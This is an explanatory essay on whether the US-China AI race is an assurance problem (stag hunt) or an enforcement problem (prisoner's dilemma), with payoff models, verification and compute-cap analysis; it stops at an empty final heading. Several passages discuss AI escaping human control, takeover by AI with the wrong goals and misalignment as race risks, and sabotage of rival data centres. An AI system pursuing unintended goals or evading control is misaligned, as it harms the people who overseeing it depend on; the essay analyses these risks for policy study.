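# Assurance problems and enforcement problems in AI governance proposals

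## What separates an assurance problem from an enforcement problem?

In an assurance problem, each actor prefers to hold back on AI development if the others do, but to race if they do not. In an enforcement problem, each actor prefers to race whatever the others do, even though all would rather everyone held back than everyone raced. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The distinction matters because most proposals to restrain AI development ask states or companies to give something up on the understanding that their rivals will too. What such a proposal needs in order to work depends on which problem the parties face.

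Suppose two governments both say that they would slow their AI development if the other did. Both will slow down only if each would actually prefer slowing to pulling ahead when the other slows, and each believes that the other will go through with it. If both have that preference and lack only the belief, they have an assurance problem, which good enough information about each other would solve. Belief doesn't help when a government would rather pull ahead, because it will treat its rival's slowdown as an opportunity to do so.

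The two governments are hypothetical for now. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the United States and China to agree to a "speed limit" for AI. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had both rejected a slowdown. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that month the two countries agreed to a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Even this agreement may overstate the appetite for cooperation, since Trump does not want to work with Xi on governing the technology, according to KSL's *Trump says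 working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

### The two games

Each government can either hold back or race, so there are four possible outcomes. Call a government's payoff R (reward) if both hold back, T (temptation) if it races alone, P (punishment) if both race, and S (sucker) if it holds back alone. The payoff covers everything the government cares about, including safety, so a government that fears losing control of its own AI will value racing alone less than one that cares only about its lead.

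Distinguishing the four results clears up some arguments. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter describes R, a pause in which China and the United States both slow the training of new systems. The opponent responds to a different result, S, in which the pause is unilateral and China races ahead.

The two-player form of the assurance problem is the stag hunt, in which R is above T and P is above S. With 4 for the best result and 1 for the worst, and with government A's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

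| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it holds back. If A expects B to race, it gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it races. The same is true for B. Two of the four cells are therefore stable, the one where both hold back and the one where both race. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who like different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one they reach. The same is true of the stag hunt, except that both governments prefer the same equilibrium, the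 one where both hold back.

The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's. In the version in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), a group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If everyone stays in place, everyone eats well. If one hunter runs off after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, that hunter eats a little and the rest go hungry. No hunter prefers rabbit to stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another is about to.

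The two-player form of the enforcement problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which T is above R, R above P, and P above S:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Racing is a dominant strategy, one that is better for a player than any alternative whatever the others do. It is dominant for B as well, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

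The tables are the same except that 3 and 4 have swapped places. In both games, a government that expects its rival to race will race too, and both governments prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ only in whether R or T is larger, which determines what a government would do if it were certain that its rival was holding back.

This makes the two problems hard to tell apart from outside. A joint race is an equilibrium of both games, so seeing two countries race is no evidence of which game they are in. Their declarations are little better as evidence. As the bottom row of either table shows, a government that has already decided to race still does better if the other side holds back (3 against 2 in the stag hunt, 4 against 2 in the prisoner's dilemma). It therefore has a reason to say "we would slow down if you did" whether or not it is true.

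Oye points out that only the ranking of the payoffs matters in a game played once, so the argument so far does not depend on the particular numbers. In the stag hunt, the sizes of the payoffs matter when a government is unsure what its rival will do. They determine the assurance threshold, which is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which the government's best choice is to hold back.

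The two governments may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs of the stag hunt and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma, B races whatever A does. A foresees this, and its best reply is to race too. The only equilibrium is for both to race, so one unwilling government is enough to cause a race even when the other would gladly have held back.

### Many players, and how one game becomes the other

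The distinction is older than the debate about AI. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, an economist's article about saving and investment, set an "assurance problem" beside what Amartya Sen called the "isolation paradox". Both are games for many players. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates them compactly. Let C stand for cooperating (here, holding back) and D for defecting (racing), let γ be the share of players who cooperate, and let u(C, γ) and u(D, γ) be what a player gets from each choice. In both games

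u(D, γ) > u(C, γ) for every γ below 1,

so that as long as anybody at all defects, defecting pays better. The games part only at γ = 1, when everyone else cooperates:

- in the isolation paradox, u(D, 1) > u(C, 1);
- in the assurance problem, u(C, 1) > u(D, 1).

With two players, the isolation paradox is the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance problem is a stag hunt. With more players, Sen's version of the assurance problem is demanding, because each player prefers restraint only if all the others hold back. If nine of ten companies are holding back, the condition fails, and each of the nine would do better to race. That seems right if a single racer could take the whole prize, but too strict if the tenth company is small and far behind. A real group of AI developers might well keep holding back even if a few stragglers didn't. Hammond makes the condition strict on purpose. In a very large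 population one player hardly changes γ, so defecting may remain dominant unless the payoff from cooperating jumps when the last defector starts to cooperate. A handful of frontier developers is different because each is large enough for the others to notice.

Hammond also remarks that anyone who wants the best result for all should want to turn an isolation paradox into an assurance problem. One way is to change the payoffs, for example by giving players satisfaction from cooperating or by making them value the rule itself. Bruns (2018) describes the same change in two-player games, where switching the ranks of some payoffs turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and further switches turn the stag hunt into a game with no conflict.

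Penalties can also turn an enforcement problem into an assurance problem. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 1.5 that is always imposed on a government that races while the other holds back would lower T from 4 to 2.5, below R, which is still 3. Holding back is now the best reply to holding back. But P is still 2 and S is still 1, so racing remains the best reply to racing, and the governments still have to convince each other that they will hold back. If instead every racer pays the penalty, even when both race, P falls to 0.5, below S, and holding back becomes dominant. A treaty whose penalties lapse once both sides have broken it is closer to the first, weaker arrangement.

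The conflict-free game at the end of Bruns's route is also called harmony. In harmony, holding back is each actor's best choice whatever the other does, so nobody needs an agreement. Roussel and colleagues model two states deciding whether to race toward superintelligence, and find that the game is harmony when both states consider losing control of such a system bad enough.

In deadlock, both actors prefer a joint race to joint restraint (P above R), and no bargain would leave both better off. A government could have that preference if it expected to win and thought winning would deal with the danger, which is one way to read what Trump told reporters in September 2026.

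Oye wants analysts to rule out deadlock when states are in conflict, and harmony when they cooperate, before considering more interesting explanations. He takes this warning from Wagner, who argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars explain with them. The warning is fair for AI, where researchers disagree even about which of the two games applies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which it is a matter of trust, as in the stag hunt.

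### Actions, wishes and penalties

In arguments about AI agreements, people often use "trust" and "verification" to mean several things at once. It helps to distinguish between knowing what others do, knowing what they want, and being able to punish them.

Actors learn what others do through verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether an actor keeps a commitment. Monitoring is the gathering part. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a United Nations panel of government experts, describes verification in much the same way. A later United Nations document lists the steps as monitoring, technical analysis and a judgement of compliance, and adds that the judgement involves "political as well as technical considerations". Inspectors can count chips, but governments decide whether the count amounts to a breach, and they may have reasons to ignore a breach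 or exaggerate one. The 2007 report also warns that when equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses, as AI chips do, a violation may escape detection, or inspectors may find the activity and be unable to confirm that it is illicit.

Even a perfect record of what others do may not show what they want. After Amodei called for a slowdown, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported in the Chinese newspaper Global Times that Chinese experts thought both American positions, for and against slowing down, were aimed at containing China. An academic in Hong Kong whom Forlini quotes called Amodei's letter "self-serving editorializing" from a country whose lead was shrinking. Amodei probably added to the suspicion by repeating, alongside his call for a slowdown, that the United States should not sell China advanced chips. Inspecting American data centres would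 not resolve this suspicion, because it concerns what the United States wants, not how many chips it is running. Penalties can also make it harder to tell what parties want. When the penalty for breaking an agreement is severe, willing and unwilling parties will both keep it, so their compliance shows little about what either would do without the penalty.

Enforcement is the ability to impose consequences that outweigh what a state gains by breaking a commitment. Verification can lead to enforcement but does not include it. *Verification*, an entry from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), puts the boundary at the point where the findings "inform or trigger a compliance process". Oye pairs the two abilities as "recognition and control", which mean telling cooperation from defection and then responding in kind. A state can have one without the other. It may see a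 violation clearly but have no way to respond, or hold a powerful economic weapon but never learn when to use it.

Not every threat is enforcement in this sense. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. This threat would punish a rival for refusing to agree. It is a separate question whether the threat would still be available and credible against a rival that had agreed and then cheated.

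People confuse assurance and enforcement problems partly because each can contribute to the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. That is the condition for restraint in an assurance problem. Yet the pact Wagman has in mind has "enforceable brakes" and does without trust, as if the parties had an enforcement problem. Both descriptions can apply if the two governments differ. If government A is willing to restrain itself and government B is not, a penalty heavy enough to restrain B also gives A the confidence it lacked. A doesn't need to know what B wants, because the penalty restrains B regardless, but A's confidence then depends entirely on the penalty.

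### One text, two uses

Four kinds of proposal recur in the debate. A compute cap limits how much compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models) a developer or country may use, for instance in a single training run. A pause agreement commits its parties to stop some kind of development, such as training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), for a set period or until they meet some condition. Under evaluation sharing, developers or governments pass on test results showing what their models can do and how safe they are. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways to test them. Britain set one up in November 2023, and the United States followed.

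A hypothetical agreement between two countries to cap compute has three clauses: neither party trains a model with more than an agreed number of operations, each declares its large data centres, and each admits the other's inspectors.

In a stag hunt, an agreement could work with only a limit and a way to verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which two countries restrict the size of new training runs to relieve the pressure to race, and verify that both uphold the limit. If both are willing parties, country A learns from a clean inspection report that country B is holding back, and does the same because it gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. The agreement needs no penalty clause because A would go back to racing in its own interest if inspectors found B over the limit, and B, which prefers mutual restraint, has nothing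 to gain by provoking that.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same clean report does nothing to restrain A. Once A knows that B is holding back, its best reply is to race, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Inspections can still work by making the inspected party fear discovery, but only if discovery has consequences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) responds along these lines to the objection that states would defect from an AI agreement. It argues that good verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the value of defecting (T in the table). The cap's three clauses are unchanged, but the cap now depends on something they leave out: what B can do about a breach, and whether B can do it before A's lead is out of reach.

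Whether inspections are meant to reassure or to deter affects even seemingly administrative details, such as who gets to read the inspectors' reports. Reassurance depends on clean reports reaching the rival government in a form it believes, while deterrence depends on bad reports reaching somebody with the power to act. A confidential inspectorate that answered only to a sanctions committee might therefore deter cheating quite well without reassuring two willing governments. If only one government is willing, the cap as drafted, with inspectors but no response to a breach, gives the unwilling one a chance at T for as long as its rival keeps to the limit.

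## Which of the two problems is the AI race?

The AI race is an enforcement problem for an actor that values racing alone above joint restraint (T above R), and an assurance problem for one that values joint restraint more. The ranking depends mostly on how much better it is to finish first than second, how much an actor improves its chance of finishing first by rushing, and how much danger rushing adds. Since 2024, several researchers have modeled these factors and reached different answers, largely because they disagree about what the winner gets and what "holding back" means.

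### A race with four quantities

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a simple version for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The model has four quantities:

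- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second, which comes from adopting AGI after the other country has developed it.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates, for example through misuse, war or loss of control over the AI.

When both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Holding back here means choosing the baseline pace, so the average payoffs are:

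- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T leaves

T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

The first part, g, is the gain from haste, which is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by racing alone, multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If g is larger than c, T is above R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if c is larger than g, it is a stag hunt. The rest of the ranking is the same in both games, because R exceeds P by c and P exceeds S by g.

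Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. A country that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so g is 0.25 × 8 = 2. Two different values of c then give two different games:

| Shared cost of haste | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

With c at 1, a country that is certain of its rival's restraint gains 1 by racing. With c at 3 it loses 1.

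Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues do not conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They put no numbers on the four quantities and describe two possible "worlds", one for each game. The model is more useful for showing what could move a race from one world to the other. Adding 100 to both A and B leaves g unchanged, so making the prize bigger for everyone has no effect. Narrowing the gap between winner and loser can have a large effect. If the countries agreed to share the benefits of AGI so that B rose from 2 to 7, g would fall to 0.75, and each would prefer joint restraint even with c at 1. But the loser has to believe that the winner will still share after winning.

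The model assumes that AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so R is the payoff from a slower and safer race, and the model fits an agreement on speed or safety standards better than it fits a ban. It also assumes that the full cost c applies as soon as one country accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. A second racer therefore adds no danger, so racing is always the best reply to racing in this model.

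Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. Suppose that one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1 and two racers lower it by 4. With the other numbers as before, R is 6, T is 7, S is 3 and P is 2. Each country then does best by racing if the other holds back, and by holding back if the other races. This is the game of chicken, named after drivers who steer at each other to see who will swerve. Reassurance would not help much in chicken, because each country wants the other to believe that it will race no matter what.

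### How likely, and how bad?

RAND's c is a single number. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, splits it into the probability of a catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would be. In this version, joint restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. Nothing changes, so R is 0. A side that builds alone is certain to get there first, but with probability p it loses control of its system. Let W be the value of winning with the system under control, and D the (negative) payoff from doom. Then

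T = (1 − p)W + pD,

which is below 0, and so below R, when

p > W/(W + |D|).

The game is a stag hunt above that crossover and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The crossover is at 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that deterrence fails for AGI unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. His reason was that a country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival's system is running. By the formula, that figure is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

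The payoff from losing to the other side does not appear in the formula, because fear of losing gives a country a reason to race only if the other side is racing. That fear does count in RAND's model, where B is part of g, because even a slow race has a loser. The form of an agreement can therefore change whether it has an assurance problem or an enforcement problem. A ban removes the risk of losing for as long as both sides keep it, while a speed limit only evens the odds. A government that fears losing above all else might accept a ban but not a speed limit.

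The weak point of the formula is the ratio of W to |D|. One reader of the post objected that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad if the winner got to decide how to use the resources of the universe. That would put the crossover at 50% or higher. People can at least argue about p using evidence from AI systems, but it is much less clear what evidence would settle how large |D| is relative to W, especially for a particular government.

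### Can the prize be large and the danger small?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the large prize supporters of an AI race usually stress comes with the large danger opponents stress. They grant the assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They derive three dangers from those assumptions.

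One danger of the race is war. A system that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that methods of control are most likely to fail during a sudden jump. A system able to overpower a foreign military could also overpower the state that built it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of the system would have as much of an advantage over their own country as over its enemies. For the United States, this could mean the end of liberal democracy even after a victory.

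If these dangers are large enough, each state prefers not to build superintelligence as long as the other doesn't build it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S, which is the order their argument requires.

They also explain why such a state might still race. For example, American leaders might see a 10% chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, they will build. They would hold back if they thought China's chance of building was, say, 5%. They don't want to win for its own sake, and race only because they doubt that China will hold back.

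Much of the argument depends on that indifference to winning, which comes from the assumption about survival. A government that wants dominance as well as safety gets something from T that Katzke and Futerman leave out. In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that the United States was ahead and should stay ahead, which sounds more like the reasoning of that kind of government.

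A state racing alone would also face less danger from neglected research on control than two states racing each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that competitive pressure causes this neglect, but a state whose rival really is holding back is under less pressure and could be more careful. Their argument is therefore a stronger reason to think P is low than to think T is low, and T determines which of the two games the states are in. The danger of provoking an attack is the exception, because a lone racer faces it just as much. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could avoid it by working in secret, given the scale of the project.

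The same gap appears in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, and revise one payoff at a time. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter:

| Step in the argument | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
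| A joint race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They devote the most space to the revision about danger, but it lowers only P and so doesn't change the game. Doubts about the prize make R and T equal. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where they add the benefits of deterrence and of cooperation on matters such as safety research and preventing misuse. That makes their conclusion look more fragile than it needs to be, because several of the catastrophes they list, including a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, could also follow from a single country's haste. If they had lowered T to reflect some of that danger, as Abraham and colleagues do, T would have fallen below R even without the benefits of cooperation.

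Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's more distinctive argument is that the winner of the race may not gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage may require a very large lead, and leads may be hard to keep. A rival can steal a model, or train its own on the leading model's answers. They report that observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research very quickly, could turn a small lead into an enormous one, but they answer that such a rapid process would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no country would have the advantage.

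These doubts are hard to combine with Katzke and Futerman's argument. If winning brings no decisive advantage, there is less reason to race, but rivals also have less reason to go to war over it. In RAND's terms, g and c both shrink, and it is not obvious which shrinks more. The risk of losing control is a firmer basis for an assurance problem, because it does not depend as much on what the winner could do to the loser.

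### When one side is ahead

The models so far treat the two sides alike, but Roussel and colleagues give one side a lead. In their model, a state that wins by racing instead of pausing has a 15% chance of losing control. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave outcomes this severe at least a 10% chance.

A state compares racing with pausing by means of a threshold for C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1. If its rival pauses, it will pause too when

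C > (w/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − q) − 1.

Here q is the state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The winner's advantage, w, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. Technological uncertainty is σ; the larger it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

For two evenly matched states, with w at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. Below it, both states race, in a world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. A separate formula puts the cost at which a state would pause even against a racer at about 8.9. Costs between 1.6 and 8.9 produce the world of Trust, which is an assurance problem. Costs above 8.9 produce Safe Harmony, their version of the harmony game. These figures are not comparable with the ratio of nine in the LessWrong post, because the starting point there is a world without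 superintelligence, while here it is a safe loss.

Suppose instead that one state has a lead, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both move at the same pace. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader will pause even if the laggard races, because it will probably still win, and will win safely. The laggard has only a 12% chance if both pause. Racing while the leader pauses raises that to about 38%, so the laggard will race until C reaches about 3.6. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stable result is therefore that the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

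Subversion is neither an assurance problem nor an enforcement problem for the pair. The leader needs no reassurance, and the laggard would not respond to any. Penalties could restrain the laggard, but so could a smaller prize: lowering w from 1 to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold from 3.6 to about 2.2. In this model the leader is more willing to slow down than the laggard if it thinks the cost of catastrophe is high enough, contrary to the usual worry that the country in front has the most to lose from slowing down.

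These boundaries are uncertain because they depend on an assumed risk of 15%. With a 5% risk, the threshold for evenly matched states rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. The model also links risk to speed, so a state that gives up less safety gains less of an advantage. In *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, which is enough to refute the claim that it never could be. They call whether the conditions hold today "a separate question".

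### Adding sabotage

Racing and holding back may not be the only options. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds destabilising new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The conditions for cooperation can appear when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend) and the spread of the technology to others. This agrees with the one-shot RAND model, where a large enough shared harm also makes restraint worthwhile.

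Sabotage can also have the opposite effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states refrain from a bid for superintelligence because they expect rivals to disable the project. The threat lowers T. If both sides believe it, neither needs to carry it out, whereas in Root's first model both sides commit sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence would last. Attacks on data centres cannot undo improvements in algorithms, which gradually reduce the need for large data centres, and the threat restrains states only if they already believe it.

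### Whose payoffs?

Governments act on perceived rather than actual risk. In the RAND example, suppose that haste actually lowers each country's payoff by 3, but both governments believe the loss is only 1. They will see a T of 7 against an R of 6, and race. Each ends up with 3 when it could have had 6. If they had known the true loss, neither would have needed a penalty to hold back. In this case, better evidence about the danger could turn an enforcement problem into an assurance problem without changing the technology.

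Better evidence might not have that effect, however. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that governments which understood AGI well enough to take its dangers seriously would also understand that economic and military dominance was at stake. Their estimates of c and of A − B would then rise together. Katzke and Futerman use the same link between prize and danger to support the opposite conclusion. Which of them is right depends on whether a government that comes to understand AGI revises c by more than it revises g, and we cannot determine that from the models.

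Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same perceptions and payoffs, and they name both assumptions as limitations. One country might, for instance, gain more from being first or be better able to push the risks onto others. They also note, when discussing a different simplification, that the United States may be more focused on building the most capable models, and China on spreading AI through its economy once somebody has built it. If so, China might lose relatively little by being second. With A at 10 and B at 8 for China, its g is only 0.5, and it would prefer joint restraint even with c at 1, while the United States, with B at 2, would not. The example is hypothetical, but it is a reason not to assume that China is the unwilling party. Apart from any difference in preferences, a government may also misjudge what its rival prefers.

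Treating the United States and China as single players is a simplification. Roussel and colleagues point to nested games, in which the people who make a country's decisions are also competing with one another. An American president faces an election every four years. The benefits of a lead may arrive before the next election and a catastrophe after it, so a president may have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma even when the country as a whole has those of a stag hunt.

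The difference is probably greater for companies. A catastrophe can cost a company at most everything it has, however much everyone else loses. Suppose a company would be worth 100 if it came first and 20 if it came second. Racing while its rivals hold back raises its chance of coming first by 25 percentage points, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 80 = 20. If racing also brings a 10% chance of destroying the company, the expected loss is at most 10, so on financial grounds it should still race. A government that counted its citizens' lives and livelihoods could reach the opposite conclusion about the same 10% risk. Abraham and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that governments steer their companies.

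A chief executive's interests differ again. One who cares about more than the company's value may put c much higher than its shareholders do, and want a rule that binds every company. But the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a harm to the country could benefit whoever holds it. A reader of the LessWrong post added a more personal motive, which is that getting superintelligence soon could let someone live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, but the heads of AI companies might well be.

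### What leaders appear to believe

There is more public evidence of how much Washington values winning the AI race than of how it views the danger. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Department of War ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", according to a forum user, Mueller, who quoted one of its memos. If the quotation is accurate, the department recognises that AI may not do what its users intend, but considers delay the greater danger. This evidence is second-hand, covers only one department, and does not show what the department would prefer if China were also moving slowly.

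Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and polls in which around 60% of Americans supported the pause or saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite government action, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the following month. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, and the White House's language since then suggests that leaders' perceptions can move in either direction. Roussel and colleagues also hold the other quantities fixed in reaching their conclusion, although the perceived advantage of winning may have risen over the same years.

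Public concern has not made American politicians keen on a halt. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they backed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to stop development. None endorsed it, and about half did not reply, according to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026). These responses reveal little about which game they think the country is in, because the question did not specify that China would stop too, and a politician who expected China to continue would reject a halt in either game.

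The evidence on Beijing is thinner and points in different directions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor its known investments supported the view that it was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded that no real AGI race was under way at the time, since governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many leading models. But in 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but in September 2026 he also rejected a slowdown. Both positions are consistent with a leader who takes the danger seriously but distrusts the United States, and with one who simply wants to catch up.

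Company leaders have been more explicit about the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described it as probably not negligible. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The post infers that, given the executives' own views, cooperation with China should be possible.

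That inference depends on how bad doom would be relative to how good winning would be, as well as on the probability of doom. If that probability is exactly 10%, the race is an assurance problem for someone who thinks doom is twenty times as bad as winning is good, but an enforcement problem for someone who thinks it is five times as bad. The inference also substitutes an executive's opinion for a government's payoff.

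The fact that these companies are all racing does not settle which problem they face either. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that they are going as fast as they can and say so themselves, but argues that going fast is not clearly good for them even on selfish grounds. A more direct test would be to ask each decision-maker what they would do if certain every rival had stopped. Surveys about the probability of extinction do not include that question, and the answers to it, like governments' declarations, might not be sincere.

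## How sure must a willing actor be that others will hold back?

A willing actor, one that gains more from mutual restraint than from defecting while its rival holds back (R above T), should hold back if its confidence in its rival's restraint reaches the assurance threshold. That threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the payoffs. We therefore can't work out how much verification two governments need just from knowing that they face an assurance problem.

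### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a government gives to its rival's restraint. If the government holds back, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise, which averages pR + (1 − p)S. If it races, it gets pT + (1 − p)P on average. Holding back is at least as good when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is what the government loses by racing against a restrained rival, and P − S is what it loses by holding back against a racing one. Solving for p gives the assurance threshold:

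p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both losses, R − T and P − S, are 1, so the threshold is 1/2. Suppose being left behind is much worse, so that S is −8 instead of 1. P − S rises to 10 and the threshold to 10/11, or about 91%. The government is no more tempted than before to race against a restrained rival, because R and T have not changed, but it loses more if it holds back and the rival races.

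The threshold takes a simple form in the RAND model, where g is the gain from haste and c is the shared cost. There R − T equals c − g and P − S equals g, so the two add up to c and

p* = g/c.

With g at 2, as in the earlier example, the threshold is 67% when c is 3 and 91% when c is 2.2. It reaches 100% when c falls to 2. At that point T equals R, and the assurance problem becomes an enforcement problem. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs. Although the numbers are only illustrative, the line between the two problems may matter less in practice than on paper. A government with c at 2.2 is willing to hold back, but it will race like an unwilling one unless something makes it at least 91% sure that its rival will hold back too.

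Each government has its own threshold, and an agreement has to satisfy both. If c is 3 for both governments, and China would lose little by being second, with a g of 0.5, China would need only 17% confidence that the United States would hold back. The United States, with a g of 2, would need 67% confidence that China would. The same inspections could then reassure China but not the United States, which would keep racing.

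### What a clean inspection is worth

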